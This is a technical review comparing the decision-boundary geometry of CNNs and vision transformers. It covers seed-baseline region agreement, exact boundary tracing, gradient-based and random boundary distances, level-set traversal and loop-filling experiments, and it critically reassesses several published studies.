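The seed baselines do show what an architectural effect would have to look like. Take one point on a plane. Suppose that, across random seeds, architecture A gives it label k with probability pₖ, and architecture B does so with probability qₖ. Two independent runs of A agree at this point with probability Σpₖ², two runs of B with probability Σqₖ², and one run of each with probability Σpₖqₖ. These are related by

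½(Σpₖ² + Σqₖ²) − Σpₖqₖ = ½Σ(pₖ − qₖ)².

The right-hand side is never negative, so on average a mixed pair can't agree more often than the mean of the two seed baselines. It agrees exactly that often only if A and B give the same labels with the same probabilities at essentially every point. For the ResNet-18 and the ViT, the mean is (83.74 + 75.13)/2 = 79.4%, and the shortfall below it is the disagreement that can't be attributed to seeds.

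Suppose, for illustration, that a ResNet and a ViT agreed on 75% of plane points. That is 8.7 points below the 83.7% agreement between ResNet runs, but only 4.4 of those points are due to a difference between the architectures. The other 4.3 arise because ViT runs vary more than ResNet runs do.

Even a clear shortfall can be attributed to architecture only if the two networks have similar accuracy and the same training recipe. The recipe matters because the seed baseline for ResNet-18 ranged from 79.8% to 87.2% depending on the optimiser. The shortfall must also be larger than the variation between different sets of training runs. Five runs per architecture give 25 mixed pairs, but these pairs reuse the same ten networks, so they provide much less information than 25 independent comparisons.

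### Blended pixels and mixup

An equal blend of a cat photo and a truck photo looks like a double exposure. It has no correct label, so when two networks disagree about it, neither is wrong. Such disagreements may be weak evidence of how the networks handle images that people would want to classify.

The results on the altered test images in the table partly answer this objection. Somepalli and colleagues made these images with flips, crops, rotations, blur, and changes in perspective, colour and contrast, so each still shows a single recognisable object. Agreement between seeds on these images is close to agreement on the planes (84.02% against 83.74% for ResNet-18), and all three measures rank the four architectures in the same order. The instability on the planes is therefore evidently not limited to blended images. But the check only compares runs of the same architecture. Repeating it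 with a ResNet and a ViT would take little compute and be more informative, since it would test the difference between families on images with recognisable content.

Some networks are trained with mixup, a form of augmentation that blends two images by weighted average and averages their labels in the same proportions. This gives the network explicit targets along lines between pairs of training images, and the edges of each triangle are such lines. The maps could therefore depend heavily on whether the training recipe included mixup.

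Somepalli and colleagues compared networks trained with and without mixup and judged the difference slight. The region score between the two versions was 0.774 for ResNet-18 and 0.808 for the ViT. The seed baselines considerably change how these scores should be interpreted. Without them, mixup would appear to affect the ResNet a little more.

For ResNet-18 the baseline is 0.837, meaning that a new seed changed the labels of 16.3% of points, while adding mixup changed 22.6%. Mixup therefore has a real but moderate effect here, unless the mixup networks are much less consistent among themselves than the ordinary ones.

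The ViT's result is stranger, because 0.808 is higher than its baseline of 0.751. An ordinary ViT apparently agreed more with a mixup-trained ViT than with another ordinary ViT. By the inequality above, independent runs could produce this result only if mixup-trained ViTs agree with each other on at least 2 × 0.808 − 0.751, or 86.5% of points. Mixup could conceivably make ViTs that consistent. Alternatively, the two versions may have started from the same random weights, which would make them more alike than independent runs, or the ablation may have used a better ViT than the baseline did. Until we know which explanation is right, we can't conclude from 0.808 that mixup leaves a ViT's regions unchanged.

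### How many planes are enough

A single plane's score depends heavily on which three images define it. Hwang and colleagues measured this on ImageNet with two newer networks, ConvNeXt-T (a CNN with several features borrowed from transformers) and Swin-T (a transformer that computes attention within local windows). They computed the region score on ten different sets of triplets, and its standard deviation across the sets was 4.49 percentage points with 10 triplets per set, 1.63 with 50 and 1.54 with 100.

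They concluded, correctly, that the score is unreliable when the number of triplets is small. With ten planes, a difference of five points could easily be chance. But if the planes are independent, the standard deviation should fall with the square root of their number, from 4.49 at 10 planes to about 2.0 at 50 and 1.4 at 100. The measured values are close to these, given that a standard deviation estimated from ten sets is itself uncertain by about a quarter. With the 500 planes of the 2022 experiment, the standard deviation would be about 0.6 points, assuming that CIFAR-10 planes vary about as much as ImageNet ones.

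Hwang and colleagues also object that 500 triplets can cover all 120 combinations of three CIFAR-10 classes but only a tiny fraction of the roughly 166 million combinations in ImageNet. This is less of a problem for estimating an average, because a random sample doesn't need to include every combination. Coverage matters more for questions about particular classes, such as whether a ViT extends its "automobile" region further than a CNN does.

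Scoring one pair of networks on 500 planes takes 2.5 million forward passes, about 4.9 times the computation of the alternative based on adversarial examples that Hwang and colleagues propose. A coarser grid would reduce this considerably. Neighbouring points on a plane usually have the same label, so 2,500 points carry far less information than 2,500 independent ones. Using the same number of forward passes on more planes, with fewer points on each, would probably give a more stable average.

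Sampling more planes can't compensate for training too few networks. With one ResNet and one ViT, even a million planes would only measure the difference between those two networks more precisely. They wouldn't show whether another pair of training runs would differ in the same way.

### Counting the pieces

The region score measures whether two maps match, but not how complicated either map is. To measure complexity, Somepalli and colleagues define a fragmentation score, which is the number of connected single-label patches on a plane, averaged over 1,000 planes. A map with one patch each of airplane, frog and bird has a count of 3, and a second, separate patch of bird would raise it to 4.

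They used the score mainly to study ResNet-18s of different widths (the standard width is 64 filters). When 20% of the training labels were deliberately wrong, fragmentation rose sharply at a width of about 10, where the network is barely large enough to fit the training set, and fell again in wider networks. Region agreement between seeds also dropped sharply near this width, so the extra fragments were in different places in each run.

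Fragmentation is useful alongside region agreement for comparing a CNN with a ViT, but can't replace it. Models A and B in the diagonal example each divide the square into two regions, so they have the same fragmentation score, yet they agree on only half the square. The fragmentation count is also sensitive to the grid, because a thin strip between two grid lines can vanish or show up as a row of separate dots. If two CIFAR-10 images are a distance of 20 apart, neighbouring points on a 50 by 50 grid are about 0.5 apart, so anything narrower may be lost.

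### Tracing the boundary exactly

The grid is unnecessary for some networks. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes the exact decision boundary on a plane, up to the precision of the computer. The method relies on the network being piecewise linear. A ReLU, the standard nonlinearity in a ResNet, passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero. As long as no ReLU switches between passing and zeroing, the network is a linear function of its input plus a constant.

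SplineCam finds the pieces layer by layer. Each unit in the first layer switches along a straight line on the plane, and these lines cut the map into polygons. Within each polygon the first layer is linear, so the units of the second layer also switch along straight lines, which cut the polygon into smaller ones. After the last layer, each class score on each polygon has the form a + bα + cβ. Within a polygon, the boundary between two classes is the straight segment where their scores are equal and higher than all the others. Joining these segments gives the whole boundary.

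The calculation is slow but feasible. Humayun and colleagues report that finding 1,000 polygons took about seven minutes for VGG16, a CNN with 138 million parameters. For simplicity, they replaced max-pooling with average pooling in their VGG experiments, so the exact boundaries they computed are those of slightly modified networks.

A class region can contain many polygons, because many neighbouring polygons share a label. On one plane through Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, a small CNN had 28,222 polygons and a fully connected network of similar size had 1,364. The CNN's class regions weren't necessarily 20 times as fragmented.

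A standard ViT has no such polygons. In self-attention, both the weights and the vectors they multiply depend on the image, and the weights come from an exponential function. The output and the boundary therefore curve as the input moves across the plane. The ViT's normalisation layers and smooth activation functions add to this curvature. One could replace all of these with piecewise linear approximations, as Humayun and colleagues did for sine and cosine functions in a different kind of network, but the resulting boundary would be exact only for the approximated network.

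It is better to map both networks with a grid. If SplineCam were used for the ResNet and a grid for the ViT, any difference between the maps could come from the methods rather than the networks. Wherever two neighbouring grid points have different labels, repeatedly halving the interval between them locates a boundary crossing as precisely as needed, even if the boundary is curved. SplineCam could then check the ResNet map by showing how many small regions the grid had missed.

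A map can also depend heavily on when training stops. Humayun and colleagues used exact tracing to follow a five-layer CNN as it learned to distinguish tabby cats from Egyptian cats. On two planes, the boundary hardly moved between epochs 50 and 100, then shifted suddenly by epoch 150, and on one of them it left the plotted area. It was nearly still from epoch 200 to 300. The boundaries of a ResNet and a ViT can settle at different times under the same schedule, so it makes sense to map both at several late checkpoints before attributing a difference to their architectures.

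## Measuring the distance to the boundary

A map of class regions shows a single plane, and the boundary point nearest to an image usually lies off that plane. To measure the distance to the boundary, one can move away from the image in a straight line until the predicted label changes. Researchers who did this with CNNs and transformers explained their results in conflicting ways. Accounting for the direction they moved in resolves part of the conflict.

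### Why the direction matters

Let C(x) be the label a network gives to image x, and let d be a direction of length 1. The boundary distance along d is the smallest positive t for which

C(x + td) ≠ C(x).

The distance to the nearest boundary is the smallest distance to a boundary in any direction. In the diagonal example, the point (0.5, 0.5) is 0.5 away from the nearest boundary in both models, but A's boundary is to the left and B's is below. Moving straight down never changes A's label. Two networks can therefore have the same distance to the nearest boundary at every data point and still have different boundaries.

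If the boundary is flat and θ is the angle between a direction d and the shortest route to the boundary, the distance along d is the shortest distance divided by cos θ. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the shortest route, and the size of cos θ is typically about 1/√3072, or 0.018. Random noise must then be about 55 times as large as the smallest change that reaches the boundary, and half of all random directions lead away from it.

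Real boundaries aren't flat, but they are close to an image in many directions at once. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the shortest route from each one to the boundary. They then searched for the shortest route at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. With an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, the boundary was within 0.25 of 98% of the images along the first direction and 89% along the tenth. A distance of 0.25 equals changing every pixel value by about one brightness level out of 255.

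No practical method is guaranteed to find the shortest route to a deep network's decision boundary. Researchers usually use the gradient of the loss instead, which gives the direction in which a very small change to the image increases the network's error fastest.

### Confidence as a clue to distance

Kim, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers*, used this substitute to compare two CNNs, ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNetV2, with two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, on ImageNet's validation images. The CNNs were overconfident, meaning their confidence was higher than their accuracy, and the transformers were underconfident. Two classes are tied on a boundary, so one would expect an image classified with low confidence to be near one. This suggests that images lie nearer to the boundaries of transformers than to those of CNNs.

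To check, Kim and colleagues moved each correctly classified image along the direction used by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simple way to make adversarial examples:

x′ = x + εd, with d = sign(∇ₓJ).

J is the loss, and taking the sign changes every pixel value by the same amount ε, either up or down. They increased ε until the network gave a wrong label, then reduced it and refined the estimate. On average, the transformers needed a larger ε than the CNNs, so the transformers' boundaries seemed to be farther away.

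Halving all of a network's class scores makes it less confident about every image, but the highest score stays the highest, so no boundary moves. Average confidence is therefore a poor way to compare networks' distances to the boundary when their scores may be on different scales. The training recipe affects the scale, since label smoothing, for example, directly lowers confidence. Kim and colleagues used ready-made weights from the PyTorch library and left the effect of training recipes to future work.

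Within one network, though, we would expect more confident predictions to be farther from the boundary. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that found this pattern in fully connected networks and CNNs. They found that the pattern did not hold for transformers, and looked for the reason in the networks' internal features.

### Following the features along a straight line

The features here are the numbers in a network's last layer before the class scores. Kim and colleagues moved each image along its FGSM direction in 50 equal steps, up to ε = 0.05 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and recorded the features z⁽ⁿ⁾ after each step. The movement at step n is

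m⁽ⁿ⁾ = z⁽ⁿ⁾ − z⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾,

and the turn θ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the angle between m⁽ⁿ⁾ and m⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. If the features move in a straight line, every turn is zero.

For ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, the path of the features turned only slightly at each step. For ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, the turns were large in the first steps and then shrank, so the path curved near the original image and was straighter farther out. The same result held on average for ten images moved in 1,000 directions each, so it did not depend on one special direction. The path also did not zigzag, because the angle between the first movement and the total movement so far rose and then levelled off, whereas a zigzag would have made it go up and down.

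Next, they measured how far the features had travelled when the label changed. For both transformers, the distribution of these distances had two peaks, with one group of images close to the boundary and another far from it. Images whose features made a sharp first turn were mostly in the far group, and those whose features moved almost straight were mostly in the near one.

The sharply turning images were also harder to attack. Kim and colleagues tried a version of FGSM that takes ten smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each, and changes each pixel value by at most 0.001 or 0.002 in total. Images with a large first turn mostly kept their correct label. However, these changes are very small, since 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level.

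They attribute this to a curved path, which makes the boundary hard to find. The gradient at the starting image gives a direction that is useful only for a short distance, so a straight line along it misses a nearby boundary and hits a more distant one.

That is plausible, but curved features don't by themselves make a boundary harder to reach. Suppose a network turns an input t into the two features (t, t²) and classifies it by the sign of the first. As t changes steadily, the features trace a parabola, yet the gradient always points straight at the boundary. The explanation depends on whether the gradient changes direction as the image moves. Comparing the gradients at the start and after a few steps would test this more directly than measuring the angle between feature movements.

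### Displacing the image first

If the curvature around an image hides a nearby boundary, moving the image out of the curved region should reveal it. Kim and colleagues added random noise to each image before computing the FGSM direction. From the displaced image, the features moved in an almost straight line, and for Swin-T the distance to the boundary was much shorter for most images. The distance shrank further when they displaced the original image along the gradient direction computed after adding noise, instead of along the noise itself. They concluded that the boundary had always been close, which would explain the transformers' low confidence.

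The experiment shows that a boundary lies close to the displaced image. It is less clear whether that boundary is close to the original image, because the displacement is large. For Swin-T, the noise had a typical size of 0.05 per pixel value, which makes the displacement as long as the entire 50-step path. An ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so the displacement has a length of 0.05 × √150,528, or about 19.4. Suppose the boundary is another 0.01 per pixel value from the displaced image, a length of 3.9. The two movements are almost at right angles, so the crossing point is about √(19.4² + 3.9²) = 19.8 from the original image. If the direct route from the original had reached a boundary at 0.03 per pixel value, or 11.6, adding noise first would have found a more distant boundary.

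A stricter test would measure the distance from the original image to every crossing point. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk did this in another study. Their results support the idea that the boundary is nearby but a single gradient step misses it, though not only for transformers.

### Convolution, attention and the layers between them

Kim and colleagues trace the difference in curvature to the networks' basic operations. Let X be the input to a layer, and move it in a straight line by adding tV, where V is a fixed change and t grows steadily. Leaving out any constant term, a convolution gives

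Conv(X + tV) = Conv(X) + t Conv(V).

The output changes by the same amount for each equal increase in t, so it also moves in a straight line.

Self-attention first computes scores for how well each pair of patches matches. If M is the product of the learned query and key matrices, the scores are A(X) = XMXᵀ, and

A(X + tV) = A(X) + t(XMVᵀ + VMXᵀ) + t²VMVᵀ.

The last term grows with the square of t, which bends the path. The exponential function that turns the scores into weights bends it further, as does multiplying the weights by vectors that also change with t.

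Kim and colleagues instead attribute the nonlinearity of the scores to the two middle terms, because they compare A(X + P) with A(X) + A(P) for an added change P. Those terms make the scores non-additive, but they grow in proportion to t, so they can't bend a path. Their conclusion that attention is nonlinear is still correct. They also show, in an example with two patches, that the amount of bending depends on the input, which fits the finding that only some images lie in curved regions.

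Besides convolutions and attention, the networks also differ in their activation functions and normalisation layers. ResNets typically use ReLU, which is linear until its input changes sign, while most transformers use GELU, a smooth function that curves around zero. ResNets rescale features with batch normalisation, which is linear after training because it applies fixed constants. Transformers use layer normalisation, which is nonlinear because it divides by the spread of the current features.

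To estimate each component's contribution, Kim and colleagues measured how much the first turn increased as the signal passed through each layer. The table shows their averages, converted to degrees.

| Component | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-Tiny | DeiT-Ti | DeiT-Ti, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| Self-attention | none | 40° | none | 44° | 38° |
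| Normalisation | 0° | 23° | 20° | 22° | 19° |
| Activation function | 19° | 43° | 42° | 46° | 41° |

In Swin-T, GELU contributes slightly more to curvature than self-attention does. The difference is small compared with the variation between layers, but it means attention isn't the only important source of curvature, or clearly the largest.

ConvNeXt-Tiny is stronger evidence for this point. It is a CNN with no self-attention, but it borrows features from transformers, including GELU and layer normalisation, and it behaves like the transformers in both curvature and the relation between confidence and distance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the curvature depends on the particular components and not simply on whether a network is a CNN.

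The distilled DeiT-Ti, a small ViT trained with a CNN as its teacher, is an exception in the other direction. Like the CNNs, it is overconfident and easier to attack. Its components bend the path only 11% to 15% less than those of the ordinary DeiT-Ti, and its activation functions still bend it about twice as much as ResNet-50's do. Such a small reduction in curvature seems unlikely to account for the whole change in behaviour. Imitating an overconfident teacher could have raised the network's confidence directly.

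### Random directions

Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information*, offer a simpler explanation for the robustness of transformers, that their boundaries are farther away. They measured the distance to the boundary in random directions and along the gradient. Distance here is the largest change to any pixel value, evidently on a scale of 0 to 255. In random directions, the average distances were 66 and 68 for two Inception CNNs and 83 and 82 for the transformers ViT-B and DeiT-B, so the transformers' boundaries were about 22% farther away.

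Along the gradient this advantage disappeared. The distances were 26 and 34 for the CNNs and 26 and 24 for the transformers, so if anything the transformers' boundaries were slightly closer. (The random and gradient distances shouldn't be compared with each other. The largest value in Gaussian noise of this size is about 4.5 times the typical one, while an FGSM step changes every pixel value equally.)

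The gradient result conflicts with that of Kim and colleagues, who found longer distances for transformers in the same kind of direction. The two studies used different CNNs, and with only two networks of each type, the choice of networks could easily reverse a small difference. The mean can also be misleading if the distribution of a transformer's distances has two peaks, because hardly any images may have a distance close to the mean.

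The results for random directions are consistent with both accounts, because a network can have a boundary very near an image in a few directions and far away in most others. Zeng and colleagues showed that two transformers tolerate random noise better than two CNNs, and they connect this with the low success rate of attacks that use adversarial examples made for other networks. They did not show that the nearest boundary is farther away for the transformers, and their gradient measurements provide no evidence that it is.

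Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the same contrast with maps. Each map is centred on one image. The horizontal axis follows the gradient, and the vertical axis follows random noise perpendicular to it. On the CIFAR-10 map, no ViT misclassified the image along the noise axis, while the ResNets classified it correctly only in a small area around the centre.

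The maps also include Big Transfer (BiT) networks, which are large ResNets that, like the ViTs here, were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. These CNNs also tolerated noise well, and the largest never changed its label on the ImageNet map. So the maps don't show that self-attention causes noise tolerance, which could come from pretraining or size instead. The maps also cover only one image per dataset, and Mahmood and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions directly from such pictures.

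### Curvature along videos and of the boundary itself

Other researchers have measured curvature in similar-sounding ways to answer different questions. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, measure nearly the same angle as Kim and colleagues, but along the frames of a natural video instead of a straight line through image space. Human vision appears to straighten such sequences, meaning the internal representation changes direction less from frame to frame than the raw pixels do.

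For natural videos, the final features of both a standard ViT-B/16 and standard CNNs followed a more curved path than the pixels. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, made the paths straighter in both families. Harrington and colleagues conclude that straightness depends on the task and the training procedure, not on architecture alone. Natural videos did not separate the two families the way Kim and colleagues' straight lines separated ResNet-50 from ViT-B/16.

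Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of the boundary surface, which can be flat even when the features follow a curved path, as in the parabola example. They compared a ResNet-50 with a much larger WideResNet-70-16, each with and without adversarial training. The two ordinarily trained networks had similar boundary distances and curvature. Adversarial training changed both much more, and it flattened the boundary. In the adversarially trained ResNet-50, 72% of images kept their label at a distance of 0.5 along the nearest direction, compared with none in the ordinary one. Both architectures are CNNs, so the comparison can't show whether a ViT's boundary is more curved than a ResNet's, but it suggests that a difference in training could easily outweigh a difference in architecture.

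Both studies associate robustness with less curvature, but Kim and colleagues found that the images with the most curved feature paths were the hardest to attack. These findings are compatible if there are two ways to resist an attack. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the image. Curvature around an image may only make the boundary harder to find by following the gradient, without moving it. If so, a better attack should succeed.

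### What a gradient-based distance can show

Mahmood and colleagues tried better attacks, which could change each pixel value by at most 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.062 for ImageNet (about 8 and 16 brightness levels). They used 1,000 images that each network had classified correctly. The table gives the share of these images that a network still classified correctly after a single FGSM step of that size.

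| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 39.5% | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 56.3% | 33.0% | 27.9% |
| Smaller BiT (CNN) | 66.0% | 36.0% | 28.7% |
| Larger BiT (CNN) | 85.2% | 1.2% | 60.9% |
| ResNet-164 (ResNet-152 on ImageNet) | 29.0% | 7.6% | 18.1% |

An attack that takes many steps and adapts their size reduced all of these figures to 0.0%. Every image tested therefore had a boundary within the permitted distance, including the 23.1% for which a single step failed against ViT-B/16. All changes here are measured from the original image, so this result is cleaner evidence of nearby boundaries than the random displacement.

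It also shows that CNNs can have the same property. On ImageNet, the single step missed nearby boundaries more often for the larger BiT than for either ViT, even though this was the network whose map was all one colour. With the larger BiT architecture, the step failed for 85.2% of images on CIFAR-10 but only 1.2% on CIFAR-100. A measurement that varies this much between datasets is a poor basis for general claims about how far a type of network's boundaries are from images.

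An adversarial example shows that the nearest boundary is no farther from the input than the example is. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) therefore uses adversarial examples as upper bounds on the distance. A short distance found by a gradient-based attack proves that a boundary is near, but a long one may mean either that the boundary is far away or that the attack went in the wrong direction. If attacks on one architecture fail more often, its boundaries will look more distant than they are.

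The same paper describes another way the gradient can fail. When training continued well past the point of best test loss, points far from the boundary increasingly had gradients close to zero. The computer rounded many of these to exactly zero, which left FGSM no direction to step in. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so even when a gradient is mostly rounding error, it takes a full-sized step in a nearly arbitrary direction.

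A better way to compare a ResNet with a ViT is to run several attacks from each image, including ones that recompute the gradient after every step, and keep the shortest distance found. This is still an upper bound, but it is tighter and depends less on how well a single gradient works for each architecture. Distances along random directions don't depend on a gradient at all, but they measure tolerance to noise, so they should be reported separately.

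## Measuring how far a class region extends

An image can lie very close to a decision boundary in one direction while its class region extends far in others. Boundary distance measures the smallest change to the image that alters the prediction. The region's extent is how much the image can change while the prediction stays the same.

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan et al., 2023) examines how far class regions extend in a ResNet-50 and in DeiT-S, a small ViT. It uses a network's confidence instead of its label. Let f(x) be the network's confidence that image x belongs to a chosen class. The level set at p contains every image with f(x) = p, and the superlevel set contains every image with f(x) ≥ p. If p is above 0.5, no other class can score higher, so the superlevel set lies inside the class region. It may be much smaller than the region,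 because a network can also assign a label with a confidence of only 0.3.

### Moving through a level set

Suppose an image moves along a curve γ(t) on which the confidence never changes. Then

d/dt f(γ(t)) = ∇f · γ′(t) = 0,

so the movement is always at right angles to the gradient. Wherever the gradient isn't zero, that leaves all but one of an ImageNet input's 150,528 dimensions, and a very small step in any of them has almost no effect on the confidence.

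The level set traversal algorithm uses this freedom to turn a source image, such as a goose, into something that looks like a target image from another class, such as a Scottish terrier. It repeats four steps:

1. Compute the difference Δ between the target and the current image.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss for the source class, and remove the part of Δ that runs along it: Δ⊥ = Δ − (g · Δ / g · g) g.
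3. Move the image by 0.01 Δ⊥, then add a correction of at most 0.002 per pixel value in the direction that raises the confidence.
4. Stop if the confidence has fallen more than 0.2 below that of the source image, and return the last image before the fall. Otherwise start again, up to 400 times.

The correction is necessary because level sets curve, so even steps at right angles to the gradient can gradually lower the model's confidence. In the ResNet-50 traversals, the correction reduced the average root-mean-square distance to the target from 0.093 to 0.008 per pixel value, which is about two brightness levels out of 255. A person sees a terrier in the final image, but the ResNet-50 still predicts "goose" with high confidence.

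The path is straighter than the algorithm suggests. If step 2 removed nothing, each iteration would shorten the distance to the target by 1%, so 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the distance would remain after every 100 iterations. The measured distances fell at almost exactly this rate, to 0.141, 0.052 and 0.019 after 100, 200 and 300 iterations. The traversal therefore blends the source into the target nearly in a straight line, and a very small tailored change keeps the original label. The final image is also an adversarial example for the target. Ordinary networks were already known to have adversarial examples close to most photographs, and the traversal adds a connected path to them.

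### The star-like structure

Balasubramanian and colleagues then drew a straight line from each source image to each final image and measured the confidence in the source class along it. For the ResNet-50, this confidence averaged 0.96, but it dropped quickly just beyond the final image.

A set is star-like if it contains a central point that can be joined to every other point in the set by a straight line that stays inside the set. The lines from the goose to a terrier, a meerkat and a cleaver look like the arms of such a star. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that there may be as many arms as images in all the other classes, though their main measurements used only five targets per source.

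They describe the star as a substructure of the superlevel set, and their results show why the whole set isn't star-like around an ordinary photograph. They used a standard attack to make a ResNet-50 confidently classify an image as the class of a second, unaltered image. Both images were then in the same high-confidence set, but over 1,000 such pairs, the median confidence on the straight line between them fell to nearly zero. The traversal finds the points that a straight, high-confidence line connects to the source, but the set also contains points without such a line.

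### ResNet-50 against DeiT-S

Balasubramanian and colleagues also measured triangles, because lines have no area. They took about 1,000 ImageNet source images and ran the traversal from each towards five targets of other classes. Any two of the five final images form a triangle with the source, which gives ten triangles per source. They recorded the network's confidence in the source class at 66 evenly spaced points on each triangle. Unlike the planes through three natural images, these triangles differ between networks, because two of the corners are optimised for each network.

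| Measure | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | DeiT-S, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the source image | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Mean confidence over the triangles | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Share of points above the source confidence | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Share above the source confidence minus 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
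| Share above the source confidence minus 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Mean confidence along the lines | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The most striking difference among the normally trained networks, 0.13 for ResNet-50 against 0.54 for DeiT-S, is mostly an effect of the threshold. A point on a triangle counts only if the network's confidence there exceeds 0.99 for ResNet-50, but the threshold for DeiT-S is 0.85. DeiT-S's confidence averages 0.94 along the lines, well above its confidence on the source images, probably because the correction step keeps raising it.

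The other rows allow a rough comparison at the same absolute confidence. For ResNet-50, 51% of points are above about 0.89 and, according to another figure in the paper, 53% are above about 0.79. About 52% must therefore be above DeiT-S's threshold of 0.85, which is close to the 54% for DeiT-S. The networks differ more at lower confidence, where 67% of DeiT-S points are above 0.75 but only 54% of ResNet-50 points are above about 0.69. These thresholds are approximate because source confidence varies from image to image.

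The normally trained DeiT-S seems to stay moderately confident over more of its triangles, and its higher mean, 0.68 against 0.56, is consistent with this. It's less clear that self-attention has much to do with it.

The standard recipe for DeiT includes label smoothing, mixup and CutMix. Label smoothing usually sets the target for the correct class at about 0.9 instead of 1, so a confidence of 0.85 may be close to the highest that DeiT-S normally gives. Mixup could also affect the triangles directly, because it trains the model to predict blended labels for blended images. If this carries over to the traversal's final images, a triangle with three "goose" corners should also be classified as "goose" in the middle. A CNN trained the same way might then have equally large high-confidence areas. Balasubramanian and colleagues did not test this, which would require only training a ResNet-50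 with and without these methods.

The score also depends on how long the traversal runs. In tests on 500 images with the normal ResNet-50, the mean confidence over the triangles was 0.91 after 100 iterations and 0.56 after 400. A traversal that stops early leaves a smaller triangle whose corners still resemble the source, which can by itself produce a high score. DeiT-S's final images were slightly farther from their targets than the ResNet-50's (0.011 against 0.008), but judging by the ResNet-50's scores at different distances, this difference would raise the mean only to about 0.58, which is well short of DeiT-S's 0.68.

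Other settings matter more. Among ResNet-50 runs that ended within 0.008 of the target, the mean ranged from 0.53 to 0.62 depending on the step sizes, a spread of 0.09, compared with a gap of 0.12 between the two architectures. Balasubramanian and colleagues sensibly used the same settings for both networks, but those settings may still suit one network better than the other.

### The order after adversarial training

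Adversarial training reverses the order of the two networks. The ResNet-50's mean rises from 0.56 to 0.83, while the DeiT-S's falls from 0.68 to 0.59. The threshold doesn't explain the difference this time, because 79% of the ResNet-50's points are above about 0.78 and only 20% of the DeiT-S's are above about 0.76. Traversals that stopped early don't explain it either. The adversarially trained DeiT-S's final images were the farthest from their targets and kept visible traces of the source, which should have raised its score.

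DeiT-S loses its lead when both networks are adversarially trained, and the CNN then leads by twice DeiT-S's original margin. This suggests that self-attention by itself does not make high-confidence regions larger. Architecture could still matter if adversarial training enlarges the regions of CNNs and shrinks those of ViTs, but these four networks can't establish that. The two robust models come from different research teams, and although both teams trained against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, the rest of their recipes may differ.

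The paper's CIFAR-10 results, which don't include a transformer, give some idea of how much the training recipe can affect confidence. Three WideResNets trained with different adversarial methods had mean confidences of 0.79, 0.87 and 0.89 over their triangles, a spread of 0.10. An ordinarily trained WideResNet had 0.86, so the ResNet-50's large increase on ImageNet isn't a general effect of adversarial training on CNNs.

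A better test would compare a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S trained the same way. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes earlier work that matched these two models in size and training to compare their robustness, so the test is practical. It should also report the share of triangle points that keep the source label, which measures the class region more directly because it doesn't change when a network's confidence is rescaled.

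### Filling loops inside a class region

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested six ImageNet networks to see whether their class regions have holes. They took four images with the same predicted label and joined them into a loop by paths that stay inside the class region. Then they tried to stretch a surface across the loop without leaving the region.

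The algorithm first tries a plain blend of the four images as the surface. If some of the checked points have the wrong label, it divides the surface into four smaller patches, moves any wrongly labelled new corner back into the region with a small optimised change, and checks again. It succeeded on all 6,000 loops, 1,000 for each network. The checks could have missed holes much smaller than half a brightness level per pixel, and because of the optimised changes, the finished surface isn't made of plain blends.

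The amount of work varied widely:

| Network | Loops filled by the plain blend | Average number of patches |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 (CNN) | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 (CNN) | 8.4% | 21,188 |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| ViT-B/16 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny (CNN) | 38.6% | 5,198 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 41.5% | 4,462 |

The difference is between older and newer networks rather than between CNNs and transformers. ConvNeXt-Tiny is a CNN, but its loops were easier to fill than the ViT's, which a comparison of only the ResNet-50 and the ViT would have missed. Newer designs often come with newer training recipes, so either could be the cause. Swaminathan and Akgün offer no architectural explanation and stress that the experiment wasn't controlled to test one, since each network had its own set of images.

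### Inputs that give a transformer the same output

The network's confidence in one class is constant across a level set, but its confidence in the other classes can vary. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter condition, grouping connected inputs into an equivalence class only if their predicted probabilities match for every class.

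Let J be the matrix of derivatives of all the output probabilities with respect to the input. For a small change v, the squared change in the output is approximately

vᵀJᵀJv.

An eigenvector of JᵀJ with eigenvalue zero is a direction in which a very small step doesn't change the output. Most of the eigenvectors are of this kind, because the probabilities of ten classes add up to one and so can vary in at most nine independent ways, while even a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values.

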